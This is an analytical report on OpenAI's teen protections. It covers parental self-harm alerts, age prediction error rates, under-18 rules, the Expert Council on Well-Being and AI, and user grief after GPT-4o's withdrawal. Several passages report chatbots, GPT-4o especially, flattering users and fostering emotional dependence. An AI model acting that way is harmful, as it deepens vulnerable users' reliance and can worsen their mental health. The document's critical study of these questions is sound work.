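If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager with a linked account may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI shares only the information it thinks the parents need to keep the teenager safe.

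At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. In August 2026, it added alerts for some situations involving eating disorders.

Movieguide reported that alerts sometimes arrived up to 24 hours after the conversation, or not at all. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* describes a test in which an tester posed as a 13-year-old for several weeks, repeatedly wrote messages about wanting to die, and concluded that the alerts had failed. BrightCanary sells a competing monitoring product, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and a reviewer might have recognised some of the messages as a test. But the messages were explicit, and OpenAI had said it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent.

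When OpenAI launched its alerts to parents, it gave no target for how quickly they should arrive. It later set a target of under an hour for reviewing alerts to adults' trusted contacts. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky were still asking how long alerts took to reach parents and how often the system missed a case.

Even a fast and accurate system would miss most crises if few families used it. Suppose 10% of teenagers in crisis have linked accounts, the software catches 80% of those cases, and reviewers confirm 90% of what it catches. Parents would hear about roughly 7% of all crises. Perfect software and reviewers would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the share of linked accounts would raise it to about 14%.

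OpenAI doesn't list emotional reliance among its reasons for sending parents an alert. If a 14-year-old stopped seeing friends and spent every evening with ChatGPT but never mentioned self-harm or an eating disorder, the parents would get no alert. They couldn't read the chats either, so they would have to notice the change themselves.

### A teenager's privacy

*Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. This is easy to defend in an emergency, because a parent, unlike a chatbot, can sit with a suicidal child or drive them to a hospital.

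But a teenager who expects a parent to hear about a conversation may stop writing honestly. ChatGPT can make this worse if it misinforms them about the alerts. In BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, the tester got ChatGPT to give something close to the real policy only after a lot of prodding, and only because they already knew what to ask. BrightCanary argues that children are more likely to try to get around the controls if they are promised secrecy and their parents then get an alert. This seems right regardless of the merits of the company's own product, which scans everything a child types.

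An alert could also do serious harm if the teenager is in danger at home. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she wants to hurt herself because her father beats her, and her account is linked to his. Her father would learn from the alert that she has been confiding in ChatGPT. Even if it didn't mention the beatings, he could demand to see her phone. She accepted the link, but she may not have felt able to refuse, and he would be notified if she unlinked the accounts.

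OpenAI described no exception for this case when it launched the alerts. Its human reviewers could in principle recognise the danger and withhold the alert, which is a good argument for having them. OpenAI trains its models to encourage teenagers to turn to teachers, counsellors and other trusted people as well as parents, but the alerts go to parents. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt, who would get the alert instead if the conversation suggested abuse. A controlling parent might well forbid this, but some children would be able to have the alert sent to someone else.

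### Estimating a user's age

Parental controls protect only the children of parents who set them up, so OpenAI also built a system to identify teenagers automatically. It announced the plan in September 2025 and began the rollout on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow "in the coming weeks". Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) linked the timing to the company's preparations for adult content. OpenAI's current help page includes special instructions for users in Italy to prove their age, so age checks have evidently reached at least part of the EU.

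The system estimates whether the person using an account is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has stated. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. These signals are only clues, because a nurse on night shifts may be active at much the same hours as a teenager on summer holiday.

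OpenAI's stated policy is to treat a user as under 18 when its age prediction is uncertain. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an age estimate with OpenAI, which then stops predicting that user's age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been put in teen mode and objected to sharing private information to leave it.

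The age prediction system can also mistake minors for adults, which leaves them with adult settings. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

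The 12% error rate may have fallen since, and 12 million may have been too high even then, because teenagers who give their true age when they sign up get the protections automatically. If half did so, and the system misjudged the rest at the same rate, about 6 million would have had adult settings. But teenagers who lie about their age are probably harder to detect, because the stated age is one of the signals the system uses.

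Adults greatly outnumber teenagers, which may explain how a system designed to be cautious could miss so many teenagers. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million adult users and 100 million teenage users, and the system misjudges 2% of the adults and 12% of the teenagers. It would treat 796 million people as adults and be right about 98.5% of them, but the other 12 million would be teenagers. It would also put 16 million adults in teen mode.

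OpenAI's promise to default to teen settings when it is unsure of a user's age means little without a figure for how sure it has to be. The company does not appear to have published that figure or its error rates. Outsiders would need the error rates for both adults and teenagers to judge whether the balance is reasonable, preferably from a test on people whose ages an independent group had checked.

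### The rules for users under 18

In December 2025 OpenAI added its under-18 principles to the Model Spec. OpenAI says its work on teenagers rests on four commitments: to put their safety first, encourage real-world support, treat teens like teens, and be open about how its systems should behave. Under the principles, ChatGPT may not engage in romantic or sexualised role-play with teenagers, even if they ask for it. OpenAI also trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships.

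OpenAI went further on 18 August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), terms of endearment are also banned, and teenagers get more frequent break reminders, some of which tell them they are talking to an AI.

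It is hard to tell how strictly OpenAI applies the rule on feelings. Read literally, the rule would stop ChatGPT from telling a 15-year-old that it is glad they enjoy talking with it, which is what it says in OpenAI's sample reply to an attached user. Yet Torney and Radesky found that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. They worry that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is allowed to claim about itself. Letting teenagers make ChatGPT warmer does seem inconsistent with designing it to discourage attachment.

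OpenAI began publishing separate test scores for teenagers in August 2026. The test uses fixed conversations, as does OpenAI's older test for adults. The table shows the results for emotional reliance and two of the other five categories.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Eating disorders | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.927 | 0.637 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.944 | 0.657 | 0.982 |
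| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.977 |

Emotional reliance was the only one of the six categories in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the June update it replaced, with the failure rate rising from 6.3% to 7.9%. This is weak evidence that the model got worse, because even with 1,000 independent conversations per model, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

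The actual test may be much smaller. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions. If that includes eating disorders, where Sol's score rose by 17 percentage points, the eating disorder test is no more informative than about 50 independent conversations per model. If the emotional reliance test were that size, the difference between 0.937 and 0.921 would be less than one conversation.

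In OpenAI's results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, after OpenAI built its rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also scored higher than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on emotional reliance. But OpenAI tested Astra with the under-18 protections turned on, so the scores don't show how it treats teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults.

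### Why the rules change at 18

OpenAI applies what it calls more restrictive thresholds to teenagers for emotional reliance, but it hasn't published them. It justifies its protections for teenagers by citing research on how they differ from adults in perceiving risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and regulating emotions. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, made a similar argument in 2025, saying that AI companions create attachment and dependency and that this is particularly concerning for developing brains.

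Teenagers also need more protection because they are still learning how to make friends, get through an argument and cope with rejection, mostly by practice. A 40-year-old who spends a year talking mainly to ChatGPT has probably acquired these skills already and may be able to relearn them, while a 14-year-old may not have them yet. The complaint about paternalism is also weaker for teenagers, because most people accept limits on what children may choose for themselves. And after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI had strong legal and political reasons to start with teenagers.

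The case against drawing the line at 18 is that adults can be vulnerable too. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, and Allan Brooks was also an adult. An isolated widower may well be at more risk than a 16-year-old with teammates and a large family. According to the help page, an account leaves teen mode when a verified date of birth shows the user has turned 18. Someone who became attached to ChatGPT at 17 could therefore lose the stricter rules at 18 while still just as attached.

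Strict rules might also drive some teenagers away. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe space would go to a less safe model. Jonas was defending OpenAI's decision to serve teenagers at all, but the same reasoning is an argument against making ChatGPT so guarded that lonely teenagers prefer a companion app without such rules. Axios cites a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers said they used AI for companionship. In Pew's survey, only 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, so the two surveys must have measured quite different things, but many teenagers evidently know of alternatives to ChatGPT.

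A different rule for teenagers on romantic role-play seems right, since adults have a real claim to choose it and children don't. The case for making the other rules depend on age seems weaker, because OpenAI's models already aren't supposed to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, or to pretend to have feelings. Applying the teenage version of these rules to everyone by default, and letting adults relax some of them, would inconvenience most adults very little. It would also make mistakes about age less harmful, because a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would still get most of the protection.

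## The well-being council and the physician network

OpenAI consulted outside experts while it built the parental controls. Many of them later joined its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members it announced on 14 October 2025. The council advises on OpenAI's general approach to well-being in ChatGPT and its video app, Sora. A separate and much larger group of clinicians, the Global Physician Network, helps shape and test the models' replies.

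OpenAI kept its August promise of an advisory group by naming the council. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the advice has had much effect, because most of what they know about it comes from OpenAI's own announcements or one Wall Street Journal report.

### The council's members and powers

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the council's eight original members. Most of them study how technology affects mental health, and several specialise in children.

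| Member | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard Medical School | Young people's use of social media |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and child development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computational study of mental health and online technology |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College, Arcade Therapeutics | Psychology, and digital games for mental health |
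| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Digital mental health care |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology for treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Effects of social media and video games |
| Robert K. Ross | Formerly The California Endowment | Public health and paediatrics |

The council members held different views of chatbots, which suggests that OpenAI was not only seeking approval. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) describes some of their earlier positions. De Choudhury had said that for people without human company, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". Dennis-Tiwary had called the use of such unreliable technology among children and other vulnerable people "of immense ethical concern". Cerioli feared that children who grow up with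 endlessly accommodating machines might become unable to handle contradiction, a concern similar to the one about sycophancy. Przybylski had co-written a study disputing that internet access has broadly harmed mental health.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI, through regular check-ins and recurring meetings. OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", and it gave the council no power to block or delay a product. That is normal for an advisory body and reasonable in one respect, since families and states will sue OpenAI, not its advisers, if a product does harm. But it means the council can have influence only if OpenAI asks for advice while it can still change its mind, and then listens to that advice.

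OpenAI says individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents of a teenager in distress, and that their feedback made the alerts more caring and respectful in tone. The tone could matter a good deal, because a frightened parent may well repeat it when confronting the child. OpenAI launched the controls before the council first met, so the members were advising as individuals. The company didn't say which control it prioritized because of their advice, or how the alerts would have been worded without it.

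OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company was working closely with experts from both groups as it prepared to introduce trusted contacts. OpenAI had been exploring that idea since August 2025, before it named the council, so the members presumably helped more with the design than with the decision to build it.

### The physician network

The clinicians in the physician network have a more direct effect on what users read than the council does. In October 2025 OpenAI said the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, had helped with the October retraining. The network also helped create tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release.

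The number of clinicians involved has probably grown. *OpenAI's mental health roadmap*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reported in September 2025 that more than 90 physicians from 30 countries had helped OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it worked with more than 260 mental health experts. The two counts cover somewhat different groups, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast the work has expanded.

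A clinician in the network may therefore influence ChatGPT's replies more than a council member, but over a narrower range of questions. A psychiatrist who rates 200 replies to lonely users can give a low rating to every one that sounds possessive, and OpenAI may then train the model to avoid that tone. Rating replies gives the psychiatrist no say in whether ChatGPT should offer romantic role-play. Some clinicians also gave OpenAI general advice, but questions about whole products go mainly to the council.

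### The missing suicide prevention specialist

On the day OpenAI announced the council, Belanger pointed out that none of its eight members specialised in suicide prevention. A month earlier, dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged the company to consult people who know what research and lived experience show about preventing suicide. Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI over his suicide seven weeks before the announcement.

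OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. It said in its announcement that it would keep learning from the physician network, and that its work with clinicians there covered crisis intervention. This is only a partial answer, because although someone with experience of crises can judge whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe, a prevention specialist on the council could also have raised broader questions. One is whether an always-available chatbot makes people less likely to confide in anyone else, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes happened to her daughter.

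The council had some relevant knowledge. In 2023 De Choudhury studied language models in mental health, with some funding from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, and reported that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. But the gap in the council's expertise apparently remained in March 2026, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*.

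The council's membership looks suitable for addressing emotional reliance alone, since most members study how people relate to technology. The missing expertise matters more for users who are both attached to ChatGPT and suicidal.

An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025), guided by the suicide prevention specialist Ursula Whiteside, was much harsher about OpenAI's safety work in general, dismissing it as "meaningless public relations gestures." It argued that a safe chatbot would have to be less engaging, and so less profitable. If that is right, OpenAI would probably overrule its advisers when they object to a product that many users want. Such a case came up two months later.

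### The warning about erotic chat

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode, its planned option for verified adults to have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT. The members unanimously opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chat could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member brought up users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it still planned to go ahead.

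The Decoder writes that the council voted, while Engadget describes only a unanimous warning. A vote would suggest that the council has a formal way to register opposition, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one.

The agreement carries some weight because the members had previously held very different views of chatbots. Their concern about minors was well founded, since OpenAI's age prediction had at one point mistaken many minors for adults. Their concern about dependence rested more on judgement. OpenAI's trial with MIT didn't assign anyone to erotic conversations, so it can't show whether they make people more dependent than other conversations do.

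An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. The company added that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time". Encouraging real relationships addresses the worry about dependence, but an erotic character seems unlikely to do this convincingly, and users who find the advice tiresome can ignore it.

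The council was also in a weak position because, by January, OpenAI could follow its members' advice only by breaking a public promise. Altman had announced erotica for verified adults on X in October, hours after the company introduced the council. The Decoder reports that he hadn't told employees beforehand, so it seems unlikely that he had consulted the council.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in March. The company said it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Its staff had raised some of the same dangers as the council, including compulsive use and the displacement of real relationships. The council's opposition may have strengthened their case, but the published accounts don't show whether it did.

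### Two names missing from the list

By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Johansen or Przybylski. The page still had its original date and contained no explanation for the change.

OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published in August, identifies Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. That would explain why she is no longer on the list, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said when she left the council or whether she was still a member when it gave its warning in January.

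Neither Przybylski nor OpenAI appears to have explained his absence. His profile for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still described him as a current member of the council in January 2026. He could have resigned, or his term could have ended. His name disappeared some time after the warning, but that isn't evidence that he left because of adult mode.

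### How outsiders could check the council's influence

A list of features the council helped with can't show how much the council changed. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations in a year and OpenAI adopts 15. If the company had already planned to do 14 of those things, the council changed one decision. To judge the council's influence, an outsider would need to see the advice, its date and what OpenAI had planned before asking for it.

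When OpenAI announced the council, it said it would share the results of the work. It has since mentioned the council's help with trusted contacts, but does not appear to have published any of the council's recommendations or meeting minutes.

No official record of dissent seems to be public either. Outsiders know about the January warning from the Journal's reporting. Without that reporting, the public record would mostly cover parental controls and trusted contacts, and OpenAI would appear to have always taken the council's advice.

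OpenAI also didn't say whether the members can examine internal data or test unreleased models. It wrote that their first session included a detailed look at its current work and introductions to the teams they would advise. To judge whether a new model makes users too attached, a member would want to see its test scores and A/B test results, preferably before launch, and not just a presentation by the team that built it.

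OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what it pays the members, if anything. According to Przybylski's Oxford profile, he "donates any profits to charity", but that doesn't establish whether OpenAI paid him. Paying experts is proper, but the amount matters because a member who earns a few hundred thousand dollars a year from the company has more to lose by objecting than one who earns a few thousand.

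Other advisory bodies disclose more. The UK government's *Register of interests for the members of the Expert Panel* (2026) covers the financial interests, outside jobs and political activity of each member of a group advising on growing up online. A similar register for OpenAI's council would show, for example, that Dennis-Tiwary co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health, that Przybylski also advised Google, and that OpenAI had previously chosen Ross to advise its nonprofit commission. These facts are already public, but readers have to find them for themselves.

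OpenAI has adopted clearer terms for other outside organisations. In November 2026 its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four that evaluate its models and safeguards on site, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols for them cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The council has a different job and may not need all of these rules, but those on conflicts of interest and publication would suit it well.

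Council members may speak more bluntly if their discussions stay private. Plaintiffs would certainly quote a published warning in court, but this is a weaker argument for privacy than it looks, because lawyers in the California cases expect to obtain OpenAI's internal records anyway. The company could protect frank discussion while publishing a short yearly list of the council's recommendations, without names, and its response to each. For January 2026, OpenAI would have needed to state only that the council unanimously opposed adult mode and why the company intended to go ahead.

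## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the grief of its users

Two months before OpenAI named its council, some ChatGPT users publicly showed how attached they were to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 and has not brought it back.

### The two withdrawals

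In August 2025, GPT-4o and several other models disappeared from each ChatGPT account as soon as it received GPT-5, with "no deprecation period at all", as Willison put it. Anyone who reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o got answers from GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, as Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The company presumably meant this as a joke, but users who thought of the model as a friend can't have found it funny.

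Altman answered the protests on Reddit the next day, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He then said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while it decided how long to offer older models, according to the journalist Joanna Stern. The plan cost $20 a month, and people who didn't pay did not get GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* complained that this abandoned many vulnerable users.

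In a long post on X on 10 August, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking this for about a year. He also called it a mistake to have suddenly withdrawn models that users depended on "in their workflows", though that phrase poorly describes what many of the protesters had lost.

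In the same post, Altman acknowledged that people had used technology, including AI, in self-destructive ways (TechRadar, *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*). He had evidently also heard from people with the opposite experience. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users’ attachment* quotes one of them in its headline: "This was great for my mental health." By 18 August, Altman had conceded that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

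OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal on 29 January, 15 days in advance. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It now considered the model unnecessary because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

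The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Only paying subscribers could pick a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that February, and 0.1% of them would be 900,000 people, but this is a rough estimate because OpenAI gave a daily share and didn't publish the number of people.

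OpenAI did not give emotional reliance or safety as a reason for the retirement, even though it had admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise dependency. That November, a member of its technical staff who posts on X as roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Roon later deleted the post, which Wu reproduces.

GPT-4o stayed available through the API. According to Wu, however, OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's from the API on 17 February 2026, and the newest fixed version left there dates from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027.

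### What users said they had lost

Many of the protesters described losing a friend, and some had named the friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wrote a farewell to Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid", and regretted not having had the chance to say goodbye.

Some users said the model had helped them through illness. Lai quotes one user who found it comforting and calming when they were "down or depressed". Another credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and added that it was "not just LLM, code to me". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said it "helped me through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life".

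Others valued company they couldn't find elsewhere, but not everyone who grieved was isolated. Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* quotes Mary (an alias), a 25-year-old woman who had come to rely on GPT-4o as a therapist. She had many friends and called her relationships with AI "more of a supplement" to those friendships. She said OpenAI had failed to understand that GPT-4o was "not a tool, but a companion".

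Some people who used GPT-4o as a tool also missed it. One user in Lai's study had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow.

The reaction also differed between languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a small study of 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, found mostly loss in the Japanese posts and more anger and joking in the English ones. One Japanese commenter had "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

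Several users, even some in romantic relationships with ChatGPT, told Stern in messages that GPT-5 was much the same. ChatGPT's memory had preserved their companions' quirks, favourite phrases and inside jokes.

### What researchers found in the posts

Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from X, dated 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. About a third of the posts therefore expressed at least one of the two, and the rest were slogans, brief complaints and other remarks.

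Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private grief into protest. Posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed" used the language of rights 52% of the time, compared with about 15% of other posts. They were no more likely to use the language of friendship and loss. This fits the idea that people resent being forced into a change, separately from what they lose by it. However, only 31 posts used such strong words, and saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to complaining about rights.

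Wu followed the hashtag for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, sorted them using Wu's definitions. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could have two reasons. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

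Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, had studied a similar loss among users of the companion app Replika, which suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection authority. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, first tried to separate grief from ordinary disappointment. They asked 120 users recruited from Replika's own online communities to imagine losing their companion, a pet and five other things they used or liked, such as a favourite app or car. On a 100-point scale, users expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favourite app (75 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than anything else except the pet (75), while a favourite brand scored 47.

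In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the same four researchers then compared the Replika episode with the arrival of GPT-5. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, 2026).

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
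| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts mentioning mental health, among those expressing attachment-related loss | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row gives the share of posts about losing an attachment that contained words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". It doesn't mean that 15% of ChatGPT's users, or even of the people who post about it on Reddit, were in trouble. De Freitas told the Gazette that the study detects language and is not a clinical assessment.

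The reaction on the Replika forums was stronger, as one would expect for an app sold as a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports a related survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Most ChatGPT users are evidently not as attached to it as the person who lost Rui was.

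The broadest study is *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), by Do, Yuan and colleagues. They listed 30 times a company changed or removed an AI that people used for companionship, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. They compared the 14 days after each change with the previous 90, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to control for unrelated shifts in mood. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal feeling by 11.5%.

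These are small changes in the share of posts. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal feeling before, about 1.1% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal feeling is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The classifier works from word patterns, so it might misclassify posts that accuse a company of killing a companion. The averages cover many platforms, so they aren't estimates for GPT-4o. The increases still deserve attention because a small rise across a large community could include some people in real danger.

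### What the grief proves

The protests show that some people were attached to GPT-4o's particular manner. They still had ChatGPT, with a model that OpenAI considered better, but they wanted the old one back. Their attachment was more specific than OpenAI's phrase "attachment to ChatGPT" suggests. Stern's contacts are a partial exception, because the memories seem to have mattered more to them than the model.

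Users' grief is not evidence that their attachment was harmful, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance requires that the attachment interfere with relationships, well-being or obligations. Mary, who has many friends, would probably not meet it. De Freitas similarly told the Gazette that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he worried that it leaves users vulnerable to whatever the company does next.

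The posts about depression and suicide don't settle the matter either. People who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health after the updates, but some had turned to GPT-4o because they were already ill. The loss may have made their mental health worse, or they may have had more need to write about it. De Freitas suspects a combination of users' circumstances, such as having few friends offline, and the apps' design.

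The posts also don't show how common such grief was. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 61,846 came from 6,270, or almost ten posts per account in Wu's data. Those 6,270 accounts equal about 7 for every million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. Many people must have been sad without posting, so this figure doesn't estimate the total, but people who join a campaign are likely to be among the most upset. They also write for an audience, so they may have made their grief sound more dramatic than it was or left out the parts they found embarrassing.

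It is unclear whether sycophancy caused users' attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn HH, the most flattering version, more than three months before users lost GPT-4o in August. The version they lost may also have been too flattering, but it was warm, familiar and good at creative writing too, and GPT-5 differed from it in all these respects at once. Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and concluded, in the words of their title, that empathy is not what changed. Their finding isn't decisive, but it is a reason not to assume that users could identify exactly what they missed.

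Replika's users also mourned when they lost a sexual and romantic relationship. People notice changes even without a new model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that about 22% of discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting within the same version. "He feels kinda...different," one user wrote.

Some of the anger in August had more ordinary causes. People had lost a working tool, and GPT-5 had technical problems and strict usage limits, which Altman promised at the time to raise. Complaints about the limits would also make the forum register as more negative in De Freitas's data, though they wouldn't explain the posts about a companion being "gone".

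Lack of notice doesn't seem to be the main reason users protested. OpenAI announced the February retirement 15 days ahead, yet Wu found that posting peaked around that time. The comparison with the earlier withdrawal isn't clean, since by February the campaign was organised, the loss looked permanent, and the people still choosing GPT-4o were presumably those who cared most about it. Still, the peak suggests that the warning did little for them.

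### Keeping the model or removing it

OpenAI had no painless option. In most independent tests, GPT-4o had been more sycophantic than later models and more likely to talk like a partner, so keeping it meant leaving the most attached users with the model most likely to deepen their attachment. Rerouting reduced this risk for some messages but interrupted the relationship. Removing GPT-4o would hurt the same people, a few of whom might be suicidal.

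The longer a model has been available, the more its withdrawal upsets users. Hardly anyone mourned HH, which was available for less than a week, but GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count, when GPT-5 replaced it. A company that finds a model's faults early can withdraw it with less distress to users, which is a practical reason to test for emotional reliance before release.

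Abruptly removing a model ends users' exposure to it at once, and would be right if the model were encouraging suicide on a large scale. OpenAI did not claim this about GPT-4o in August 2025, and it restored the model for subscribers within days, which would have made no sense if it were true. The sudden removal therefore hurt people without an emergency to justify it.

Advance notice helps somewhat. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of a conversation with an AI reduced people's sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. But the companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it closed in 2023, and many of the 58 users in a study by Jaime Banks still described the closure as a death. Do and colleagues found no immediate benefit from good communication in their Reddit data, though with only 19 events they could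 easily have missed such an effect.

OpenAI has given some of its other customers much more notice than it gave GPT-4o's users.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About three months |
| ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in the API, February 2026 | About three months |
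| GPT-5.1 in the API, April 2027 | Six months |

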